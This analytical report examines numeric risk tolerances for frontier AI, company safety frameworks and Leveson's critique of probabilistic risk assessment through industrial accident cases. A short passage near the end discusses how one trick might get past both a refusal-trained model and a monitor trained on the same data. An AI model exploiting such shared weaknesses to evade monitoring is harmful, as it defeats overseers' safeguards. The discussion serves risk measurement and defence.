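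A company could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating an AI model's risk before release and adding safeguards until the estimate fell below the threshold. It could also use the threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds in advance. It would use a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, to find the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. At release it would then only have to test what the AI model can do. Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This approach resembles the NRC's practice of judging its rules by its safety goals and licensing plants by the rules.

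In both uses, Koessler and colleagues want the threshold to inform the decision but not determine it, at least until estimates become more reliable. If the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release, or run further in-depth tests with outside evaluators. A company might also find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and leave it unchanged, because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Letting companies discount estimates they distrust weakens the proposal a good deal. Koessler and colleagues regard all current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, so a company would nearly always have a reason to set aside an estimate it didn't like.

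They give several causes for the unreliability. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about malicious groups and society's weak points. They still think the thresholds are worth having, partly because they let companies measure different dangers in the same unit. Without a common unit, a company might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. A threshold set beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, although it gives the company a motive to find less risk.

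Whoever sets a numeric threshold first has to decide which risks it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. An AI developer with a separate limit for each of twenty scenarios could meet all of them and still carry a large overall risk.

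Koessler and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance over 12 months, to fit the business year, but that would leave out a group that needs several years to develop a biological weapon. The tolerance would probably have to cover the whole world. It would also have to specify which harms count as the developer's, perhaps including attacks by malicious users but excluding harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

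For dangers that exist without AI, such as cybercrime, the proposed tolerances would apply only to the increase in risk that a model causes. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. If companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could justify reckless behavior by assuming that the others will be reckless too.

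Regulators have mostly copied one another's tolerance levels, and many limit the risk to any one person to 1 in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are at one end of that range and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are at the other. A regulator borrowing a number for AI could justify almost any value in that range, which spans a factor of 100,000.

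The alternative is to weigh costs against benefits, which Koessler and colleagues think may be necessary because no other industry offers benefits comparable to AI's. Shipping regulators tried something similar when they applied aviation's ratio of deaths to revenue to ships, but a ratio like this would miss much of what AI might contribute to science, because it would never appear as revenue. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is about how high a chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A planner who expects enormous growth might accept a risk far above anything in nuclear power.

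*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes numeric risk thresholds for companies. It uses Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), in which higher levels require stronger safeguards. It recommends that companies set the threshold for ASL-4, or their own equivalent, between 0.01 percent and 0.00000001 percent per year, and the threshold for ASL-3 a hundred times lower. The range covers six orders of magnitude, so companies could still choose very different thresholds. The figures also apply to the risk before safeguards. They determine when a model needs stronger protection, but they do not limit the risk that remains once that protection is in place.

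### Pairs of capability and safeguard levels

SaferAI, a non-profit, has gone furthest in turning a numeric tolerance into instructions for developers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) calls for every developer to commit to a risk level that it will not exceed, eventually expressed as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. While severity remains hard to quantify, a developer may describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability. The paper's example allows at most a 10 percent chance per year that somebody damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help.

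Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by severity applies to the long-run version of a tolerance. Limits on particular scenarios avoid this objection if they cover the worst cases.

Next, developers translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A Key Risk Indicator measures danger, usually through a model's score on a test, and a Key Control Indicator measures how well safeguards work, such as how often users get around them. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. If it doesn't, the developer must pause development until it does. The tolerance is therefore more binding here than in the proposal by Koessler and colleagues.

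In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must protect the model against theft to the third level of a published security scale. This is meant to keep the risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1 percent per year. They choose the benchmark tasks by asking experts which ones a model would have to manage before it made a real attack more likely. Fixing any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that current methods cannot yet establish such links. Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit had the same difficulty translating between risk and capability, according to an OECD report also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

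A company can treat its tolerance as a budget, allowing more risk from one capability, such as coding, which makes cyberattacks easier, and less from another. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems. If a dozen companies each used the whole budget, society would bear twelve times the intended risk, so somebody would also have to divide the budget among them.

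Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should choose the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. However, they misread the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour as the limit for all catastrophic accidents together. It applies to each kind of failure. An AI regulator who made the same mistake would set a limit a hundred times stricter than aviation's.

| Proposal | Harm | Limit | If a developer exceeds it |
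|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | Governments should not allow the system |
| IAPS | Risk from a model before safeguards | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year (ASL-4) | The model needs stronger safeguards |
| Koessler and colleagues | For example, economic damage from cybercrime | An increase of Y percentage points, with Y left open | The company takes it into account, and perhaps notifies a regulator |
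| Campos and colleagues | Damage to critical infrastructure (illustration) | 10 percent per year | The company adds safeguards or halts development |
| Campos and colleagues | About $500 million in damage (fictional) | 1 percent per year | The company adds safeguards or halts development |

SaferAI has also begun building the risk models its framework requires, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks. Its researchers announced the project in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* because they had found little public work on modeling such risks or on the data needed to model them.

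### A worked example with invented numbers

The arithmetic behind such a pair is short. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that ten groups a year make a capable attempt at some catastrophic attack and that a fifth of them try to use a certain AI model. If the model helps a group, its chance of success rises by 1 percentage point. Without any safeguards, the model would cause this many additional successful attacks per year:

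10 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02

That is one every 50 years. Suppose the tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per year. The model's safeguards block most requests for help, and *f* is the fraction of these groups that get the help anyway. The developer meets the tolerance if

0.02 × *f* ≤ 0.0001, so *f* ≤ 0.005

The safeguards may fail for at most 0.5 percent of groups, or one in 200. If a more capable model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the risk without safeguards is 0.1 per year, and the safeguards may fail for at most 0.1 percent of groups.

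A developer can also start with its safeguards and calculate the resulting risk. If the best safeguards it can build fail 2 percent of the time, the first model's risk is 0.0004 per year, four times the tolerance. Under the SaferAI framework, it would have to improve the safeguards or hold back development so that the model added no more than 0.25 percentage points to a group's chance of success. Under the approach of Koessler and colleagues, the same result might lead to a notice to the regulator. IAPS would classify the model by its risk before safeguards, which is 200 times the loosest ASL-4 threshold.

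The inputs come from very different places:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attempts per year | 10 | Guess; intelligence agencies might know of some |
| Share that try this model | 20 percent | Guess |
| Added chance of success | 1 percentage point | Guess, though tests of how much the model helps people can inform it |
| Tolerance | 1 in 10,000 per year | Political choice |
| Safeguards' failure rate | at most 0.5 percent | Result of the calculation; testers can partly check it |

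The three guesses are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If each is too low by a factor of three, the risk without safeguards is 27 times higher than guessed, and the developer needs nearly perfect safeguards that fail at most once in 5,400 cases. If each is too high by the same factor, rather poor safeguards that fail about once in seven cases would be enough. A factor of three is not a large error in a guess at how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack next year.

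The failure rate also has to measure a group's chance of getting help at least once across all its attempts, because a group that fails once will rephrase its request and try again. If each request has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through and a group makes 100 independent requests, its chance of getting help at least once is 39 percent. To keep that chance at 0.5 percent, no more than about one request in 20,000 may get through. A tester who puts the per-request rate directly into the formula will therefore greatly understate the risk.

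The example also covers only one kind of attack with one model. If the 1 in 10,000 tolerance has to cover five equally likely kinds of attack, each gets a fifth of it, and the safeguards can fail no more than 0.1 percent of the time, even with the weaker model.

### What regulators and companies do

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement for a risk tolerance. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Code commits signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", one for each risk they have identified, and to explain how these guide their decisions. Signatories can define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by probabilities. They must leave a safety margin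 for errors in their tests and weaknesses in their safeguards, and they may express their estimates of probability and severity in words. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a number like those above. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but leaves the content of any tolerance to the developer.

In most safety-critical industries the government decides how much risk is acceptable, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found for nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, by contrast, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. Their agreement with governments let them define these by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Nearly all defined them by capabilities.

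The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, defends that choice. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes numeric risk thresholds as "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators could rely on accident data and well-understood failures, while AI has little history, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum also wants broad international discussion before anyone decides how much risk is acceptable. It thinks numeric thresholds could provide a more direct basis for decisions once reliable methods of estimation exist. The companies behind the Forum have an obvious interest in avoiding a hard limit, but its technical reasons are almost the same as those of Koessler and colleagues, who favor risk thresholds.

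Researchers outside the industry haven't agreed on a number either. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought experts together to begin work on standard risk tiers, because companies' separate systems make it hard to compare developers or see the overall risk.

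SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On defining a risk tolerance, all but Meta (22 percent), OpenAI (16 percent) and xAI (13 percent) scored below 10 percent.

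Some companies have defined the severity part of a tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. None of the twelve companies gives the probability at which such a harm would become unacceptable or describes a process for choosing a tolerance. Google DeepMind sets no acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds (misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

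SaferAI wrote the standard and scored the frameworks against it, and it helped G42, one of the companies, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues describe the standard as aspirational, and they scored only the commitments in the documents, so a company could have an unpublished numeric tolerance. The difference between 13 and 22 percent therefore deserves little weight. The absence of any stated probability depends much less on the scorers' judgment.

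Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the scoring. But in April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still found that developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether risk is acceptable, and that this often leaves out how likely the harm is. It also found that companies increasingly judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's.

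GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* justifies the practice on the grounds that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to quantify the absolute risk well, but comparisons can still be meaningful. The NRC made a similar distinction when it kept using the Reactor Safety Study's methods for comparisons. But an AI company's baseline moves with every release, while a nuclear plant's stays fixed. Ten successive models, each 10 percent riskier than the last, would make the risk 2.6 times as high without any single step looking large, and only a fixed limit would catch the increase.

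SaferAI's researchers think companies already have numeric tolerances but don't state them. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, they describe an argument they have often encountered. One person considers Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards too weak because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people. Another replies that the chance is about 5 percent and that this is acceptable, given the risks of doing nothing. The researchers say capability thresholds hide such disagreements without settling them. They are probably right that anyone who approves a release has accepted some risk. But that person may not have been able to say how much, and a figure of 5 percent given during an argument may only reflect how worried the speaker is.

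## The argument that design and organizational hazards have no credible probability

A company can compare its risk with a numeric tolerance only if somebody can put a credible probability on flaws in a model's training and in the company's own decisions. Leveson thinks nobody can. She has made the case piecemeal over many years, and the premises have to be collected from several of her books and papers:

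1. Losses in complex systems come mostly from flaws in design, requirements and management. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, writes that accidents in which every part works as specified are becoming more common. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, see organizational factors in almost all accidents.
2. Such flaws are not random events. Leveson contrasts them, in the same 2011 book, with component failures, which engineers usually treat as random.
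3. Data from past systems do not transfer to new designs. This is a main argument of Leveson's 2019 paper on the risk matrix, a table that engineers use to rank hazards by severity and likelihood.
4. Analysts multiply the probabilities in an accident chain as if the events were independent, although common causes link them. Leveson argues this in the 2011 book's section on PRA.
5. Hardly anyone checks the resulting estimates. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, finds very little scientific data to validate PRA, especially for systems that include software and people.
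6. Anyone who knows a design flaw well enough to measure it should fix it instead. She gives this advice near the end of her 2011 critique of PRA.

Leveson draws three conclusions from these premises and sometimes shifts between them within a paragraph. In 2015 she writes that many of the errors behind accidents are not stochastic (random), so no probability can describe them. Elsewhere she says only that nobody can predict the likelihood accurately, which leaves open the possibility that it exists. She also argues that estimating it is harmful, because engineers who trust a low number stop looking for design errors.

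If design hazards have no probability, better methods cannot produce one, and a numeric tolerance for these hazards is meaningless. Whether they have one depends on what a probability is. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) lists at least four interpretations. A flaw in a design that engineers build only once has no probability if probability means long-run frequency, but anyone unsure about the flaw can assign it one if probability means degree of belief.

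The claim that nobody can credibly estimate the probability is more modest, and better data might overturn it. The claim that an estimate does harm depends on how people react to the number. An estimate's accuracy doesn't settle this, because people could stop looking for flaws after seeing an accurate estimate or ignore a bad one.

Leveson claims that most losses come from design and management, but she does not count accidents to support this. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) argues plausibly that better engineering has made component failures rarer, so other causes account for a larger share of the remaining losses. But in 2019 she still wrote that methods based on component failure leave out "many (most?)" of the causes. The argument holds even without "most", because if design and management flaws contribute a substantial part of the risk and analysts leave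 them out, the estimate will be too low.

### The relief valve and its indicator light

Leveson's clearest case is a US Air Force system with two relief valves, a main one for releasing excess pressure and a backup in case it stuck. An operator commanded the main valve to open, and the indicator lights showed that it had, but it was still closed. He did not open the backup, and the system exploded.

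Engineers had wired the light to show whether power was reaching the valve, so the operator could not tell the valve's position from it. Analysts had done an extensive PRA and correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered how the light was wired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each valve sticks on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both stick on 1 demand in 10,000. But an operator who trusts the light will never open the backup, so the protection fails whenever the main valve sticks, on 1 demand in 100. The 1 in 10,000 figure is correct for both valves sticking, but it understates the chance that the protection fails by a factor of 100.

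Leveson concludes that the probability of the design error was "not quantifiable", but the case only partly supports this. Given the wiring, the accident had a probability, because it happened only when the main valve stuck. The engineers' error in wiring the light had no obvious probability. Yet Leveson also calls this kind of wiring a common practice and says it has contributed to a surprising number of accidents. At Three Mile Island, for example, an indicator showed that a valve had been ordered closed when it was stuck open. An inspector could check a few hundred such circuits and report how many have the flaw. A familiar kind of design error can therefore have a frequency, and "not quantifiable" is a much better description of errors that nobody has thought of.

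An inspector who did this would also know which circuits to rewire, and rewiring is cheap, so Leveson's advice to fix the flaw is clearly right here. The case is weaker evidence that the PRA did harm, since the engineers might have overlooked the wiring even without the PRA.

### Bhopal and the arithmetic of independence

In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tons escaped. According to Leveson, the refrigeration unit, the scrubber that should have neutralized the gas, the flare tower, the water sprays and various instruments were all out of operation at the same time. If each of these five protections had been out a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been out together only 1/100,000 of the time.

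The failures were not independent. Demand for the chemical had fallen, the plant was running at less than half capacity, and Union Carbide was pressing its Indian managers to reduce losses. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff. To save money, they also turned off the refrigeration that should have kept the chemical at or below 5°C, and stored it at nearly 20°C. They then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C and stopped logging temperatures. Union Carbide's lawyers later blamed sabotage for the water, but sabotage would not explain why so many protections were out of service.

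The effect of a common cause is easiest to see with two checks that each miss 1 dangerous case in 1,000. The general rule, which the National Academies gives for any chain of events, is to multiply the probability of the first miss by the probability of the second *given the first*:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If checks A and B are independent, A missing a case doesn't change the chance that B misses it, and both miss 1 case in a million. But if the same flaw defeats both, B misses every case that A misses, and the two together are no better than A alone.

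| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Making each check twice as good helps much less than finding out which row applies.

Probability theory has always had a rule for dependent events, so multiplying as if events were independent is the analyst's mistake, not a defect of PRA. Leveson says analysts would most likely have made this mistake at Bhopal, but she doesn't cite an actual assessment of the plant. Good analysts, including the NRC's, look for shared causes. They can find a shared sensor in a plant's drawings, but the drawings don't show future budget cuts. Somebody assessing Bhopal when it opened would have had to guess that managers would halve the staff a few years later.

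A later analyst could have made a much better estimate, because a safety audit two years before the accident had reported leaking valves, bad gauges and an inoperative alarm at the flare tower. With that audit, an analyst would have set the probability of several outages close to 1. The managers could also have used it to decide what to repair, but they did not follow up on it.

The protections would have been inadequate even if they had been working. The escaping gas had nearly two and a half times the pressure the scrubber could handle, and it left the stack at 108 feet, while the water curtain reached only 40 to 50 feet. A PRA based on how often the equipment was available would not have accounted for these design limits either.

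### The Boeing 787 battery

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and soon afterwards a battery on a second 787 started smoking. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours (Skies, *NTSB identifies origin of 787 battery fire*).

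If Boeing's figure had been right, the expected number of events in 52,000 hours would have been

λ = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

For rare, independent events the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing two or more:

P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ 0.0000135

That is about 1 in 74,000. An airplane has many systems, which makes it more likely that at least one estimate would look bad by chance. But even if Boeing had made a hundred such estimates, all correct, the chance that any would have looked this bad so early is about 1 in 740.

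The sources differ slightly on the numbers. The NTSB's chairman spoke of two events in fewer than 100,000 hours, which would raise the chance of seeing that many at the estimated rate to about 1 in 20,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, which has a chance of about 1 in 390,000 at the same rate. Quartz's *The one-in-a-billion risk of battery fire that happened twice in 52,000* gives a different estimate, less than one in a billion hours, but for battery fire rather than smoke. Leveson's figures, an estimated rate of one in 10 million hours and two events in 52,000 hours, are accurate for smoke.

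Boeing had relied on experience with other kinds of battery and on the supplier's record of 14,000 lithium-ion cells over millions of operating hours, as its engineer Mike Sinnett explained in AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013). These past data did not transfer to the 787's battery. The fault tree that the Japanese investigators received also left out the risk that heat would spread from one cell to the next. Boeing had tested for this and found no sign of it. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire, Japan Airlines Boeing 787-8* (2014) includes manufacturing defects in the cells among its safety issues, a cause that the supplier's earlier record might not have reflected.

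The case is also evidence against Leveson's argument, because experience showed within months that Boeing's number was wrong and suggested a better one. Two events in 52,000 hours are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 7,200 hours to one per 215,000 (a 95 percent interval). Even the lowest rate in that range is far above one per 10 million hours. If Boeing had only rated the event "improbable", it could have called the two incidents bad luck, and nobody could have calculated how unlikely they were under that rating.

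An estimate can be refuted this quickly only if it is far off and the event happens often enough to count. Confirming the estimate with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 30 million flight hours without an event. For a catastrophe with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year, the same test would take about 30,000 years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times the tolerance, the first catastrophe would typically take about a century to occur. Experience can therefore test an estimate of battery smoke much sooner than an estimate of crashes, so risk analysts who want to check their numbers have to break a catastrophe down into more frequent events like the smoke.

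### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Where no operating record exists, having several teams assess the same plant is a partial check on their estimates. In a European project from 1998 to 2001, seven teams from research institutes, consultancies and a regulator analyzed one ammonia storage facility. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. One team judged likelihood only by the number of safety barriers. The others calculated yearly frequencies for a common list of accidents, and their estimates for some accidents differed by a factor of more than 10,000.

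Part of the spread came from misunderstandings. For one pipe, a team assumed a length of 10 meters and others assumed 800 or 900. Some teams allowed for the time that equipment was idle and others didn't. Teams also took different failure rates from the same data source. The coordinators then fixed the lengths, operating hours and number of deliveries and asked for new estimates:

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After common assumptions |
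|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly one to two orders of magnitude. The spread is wider in the rows for the ship's arm and the truck's tank, in the tank's case because one team's estimate rose about 600-fold.

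One team divided the truck unloading arm accident into four possible causes: the arm could rupture, the truck could move by accident, a flange could be defective, or somebody could connect the flanges badly. Failure data existed only for the rupture, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. Its estimate may have been too pessimistic, but it illustrates what happens when analysts add human mistakes to a calculation otherwise based on component data. For any limit a regulator set for this accident between 1 in 270 and 1 in 6.7 million per year, one team in the first round would have found the plant acceptable and another would have found it unacceptable.

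The exercise didn't cover human and managerial factors in any detail, so the spread in estimates for organizational hazards would presumably have been larger. The teams also gave too little indication of how much their estimates might differ. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

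Leveson cites the ammonia project as one of the few scientific evaluations of PRA, all with poor results. This is fair for the absolute numbers. Whatever the true frequency of an accident with the truck arm, at least one team's first estimate was wrong by a factor of 150 or more. But all the teams found the most important accidents, and those that calculated frequencies largely agreed about the ranking. Four of the six put the ship's unloading arm first, and all six put a truck's tank among the least likely to rupture. A company could have used any of these analyses to decide what to improve first, which is how the NRC's staff kept using PRA after the Lewis review.

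Agreement between teams would not have proved much either, because teams that use the same failure data and overlook the same design error will reach the same wrong answer.

### Accidents rated at one in a billion

Leveson wrote in 2015 that many major accidents happened in systems for which somebody had calculated a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less. She names Chernobyl, Fukushima, Texas City (a refinery explosion in 2005), Deepwater Horizon, the Therac-25, and the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. She gives no reference for these seven and no unit for the probability. If it is per hour, 10⁻⁹ equals about 1 in 114,000 per year.

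The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, comes closest. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents in 1993, reported that the manufacturer's fault tree put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, so one of the two numbers meets her threshold. The manufacturer had explicitly excluded remaining software errors from the analysis, and software errors contributed to the overdoses. *Risk Estimation and the Therac-25 Accidents* (2020) notes that *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* also quotes William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything under enough torture.

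Challenger does not belong on the list. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Even spread over the hours of a week-long mission, the managers' figure is about 60 times Leveson's threshold. It was still far too low, since Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. One of the 112 flights before Columbia's loss in 2003 had already ended in disaster, so a figure near a billionth would have been hard to defend.

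The Shuttle is also the best counterexample to Leveson's claim that nobody can estimate such risks. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was quite close to the actual loss rate of 1 in 68, or two shuttles in 135 flights. Both losses had design and organizational causes.

If Leveson's threshold of one in a billion is per year, it's unlikely that anyone calculated a probability that low for Chernobyl or Fukushima. Even the Indian operator's estimate for Kudankulam, the most optimistic in Raju's comparison, was one in 10 million per reactor-year, a hundred times the threshold. If the threshold is per hour, any estimate below one in 114,000 reactor-years would meet it. Leveson cites no calculation for Texas City or Deepwater Horizon, though for Deepwater Horizon she describes a widespread belief in the industry that blowout preventers never failed.

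Her evidence from aviation is stronger, though secondhand. She cites a report by Follensbee on five accidents and one near accident involving large transport aircraft, all with calculated probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or less. In several cases, people had concluded from the calculation that protection against the event was unnecessary. These cases are the most direct support for the conclusion that estimates do harm. The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) names four airliner accidents that raised questions about how the FAA certifies aircraft, but this is not evidence for any particular probability.

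A list of accidents cannot show how accurate the estimates were overall, because it leaves out every system that got the same rating and never had an accident. Even if every estimate were correct, the airplane type in the earlier FAA example would still have about 37 catastrophes. To judge the estimates, someone would have to collect every one-in-a-billion rating and count how many of the rated events occurred.

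### Replies from defenders of risk assessment

Defenders of PRA can accept nearly all of these cases and answer that they show bad assessments rather than a bad method. In 1994 American F-15 pilots shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after communication broke down between the helicopters, the fighters and the controllers. Leveson found that the official 2012 risk assessment for a Black Hawk upgrade did not include this combination of conditions. But the accident was 18 years old by then, and any analyst could have included it. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the University of Illinois to bring social and organizational causes into PRA.

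Leveson replies that the omissions are systematic. Analysts who do not know how to get a failure rate for management or software either leave them out or make up a number. Miller (2022), an engineer with years of experience in quantified risk assessment, supports her. He looked back over his projects and found that he had never learned anything new from the numbers. In his view, quantified assessment can neither identify hazards nor challenge an analyst's beliefs about a system. This is one person's experience, but it fits the relief valve case, where calculations about the two valves would not have led anyone to the wiring. A hazard analysis done before the calculations might have, and a company can do both.

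The advice to fix flaws instead of measuring them assumes that somebody knows how to fix them. Dulac and colleagues, in a paper that Leveson co-wrote, report that foam had been breaking off the Shuttle's external fuel tank for two decades and that every attempt to stop it had failed. At any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed the Shuttle to fly with unresolved problems in critical components. Dulac and colleagues call deciding which to tackle first difficult in itself. Engineers want estimates for this kind of decision, even rough ones. Leveson would rank problems by how strong the available controls are, which is useful, but an engineer with two uncontrolled problems and money to fix one would still have to judge which is more likely to kill someone.

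Leveson relies on judgments of likelihood herself. Her 2015 paper proposes replacing numerical estimates with two categories, possible and impossible, and asks engineers to take seriously anything that could happen in a system's lifetime. She classes a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible for practical purposes, because it has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more likely. That is an estimate of a very low probability from past data. She concedes that one could reasonably call her test a judgment of likelihood, but answers that using only two categories leaves less room for error. She may be right, but her concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that no probability exists.

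### Applying the premises to trained models

Engineers design an airplane part by part and can search the drawings for a light wired to the wrong signal, but a trained model has no such blueprint. This strengthens Leveson's case that unknown flaws will escape the analysis, but it weakens her advice to fix what one can measure. A developer may be able to count how often a model gives dangerous help without knowing how to remove the behavior. Further training might stop it in the cases that testers tried but not in others. The developer could still withhold the model or add safeguards, and the measured frequency would help it decide.

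Training also gives developers an experiment that most designers lack. They can repeat a training run with different random starting weights and a different order of data, and count how many of the resulting models have a certain flaw. If 3 models out of 20 have it, the design flaw has a frequency in the ordinary sense. The method is practical for small models and very expensive for the largest ones. It would also miss the common causes, since a flaw that comes from the shared data or training objective would probably appear in all 20 models. (Models usually choose their words partly at random as well, which raises a separate question about probability.)

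Past data are a poor guide to a new model that can do things its predecessors could not. A year of harmless use of a model that could not help build a weapon is no evidence about one that can. Developers have an advantage over Boeing, because they can put millions of requests to the finished model before release, and Boeing could not fly a fleet for 10 million hours before the 787 entered service. But testers' requests may differ from those of users, just as the conditions behind the supplier's battery records differed from service on a 787. AI developers also face malicious users, who will search for requests that the testers missed.

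The premise about common causes applies to AI with little change. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send, and have a second model monitor the answers. If the monitor is a copy of the first model, or was trained on the same data, one trick may get past both. The developer can measure this, which nobody did at Bhopal, by sending the requests that got past one safeguard to the next and seeing which row of the table above applies. The result would hold only until users found a new trick, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement after release.

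Organizational hazards apply directly to frontier AI because its developers are ordinary companies. A developer that falls behind a competitor may shorten its tests or reassign the people who watch for misuse. A risk estimate made before such a decision would be as out of date as an assessment of the Bhopal plant made before the staff cuts.

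## Whether random sampling gives language model failures a probability

Leveson's claim that software does not fail at random fits a conventional program, which gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and answer it on the next. This is much like the failure of a relief valve that sticks on 1 demand in 100, to which engineers do assign a probability.

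Whether the comparison holds depends on which probability a regulator wants to know:

- The per-prompt probability is the chance that a model gives a bad answer to one particular prompt (the text that a user sends).
- The failure rate is the share of all requests that get a bad answer. It depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs that the model will meet in use.
- The chance of catastrophe is the chance that bad answers lead to one. A risk tolerance limits this, and not the other two.

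### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

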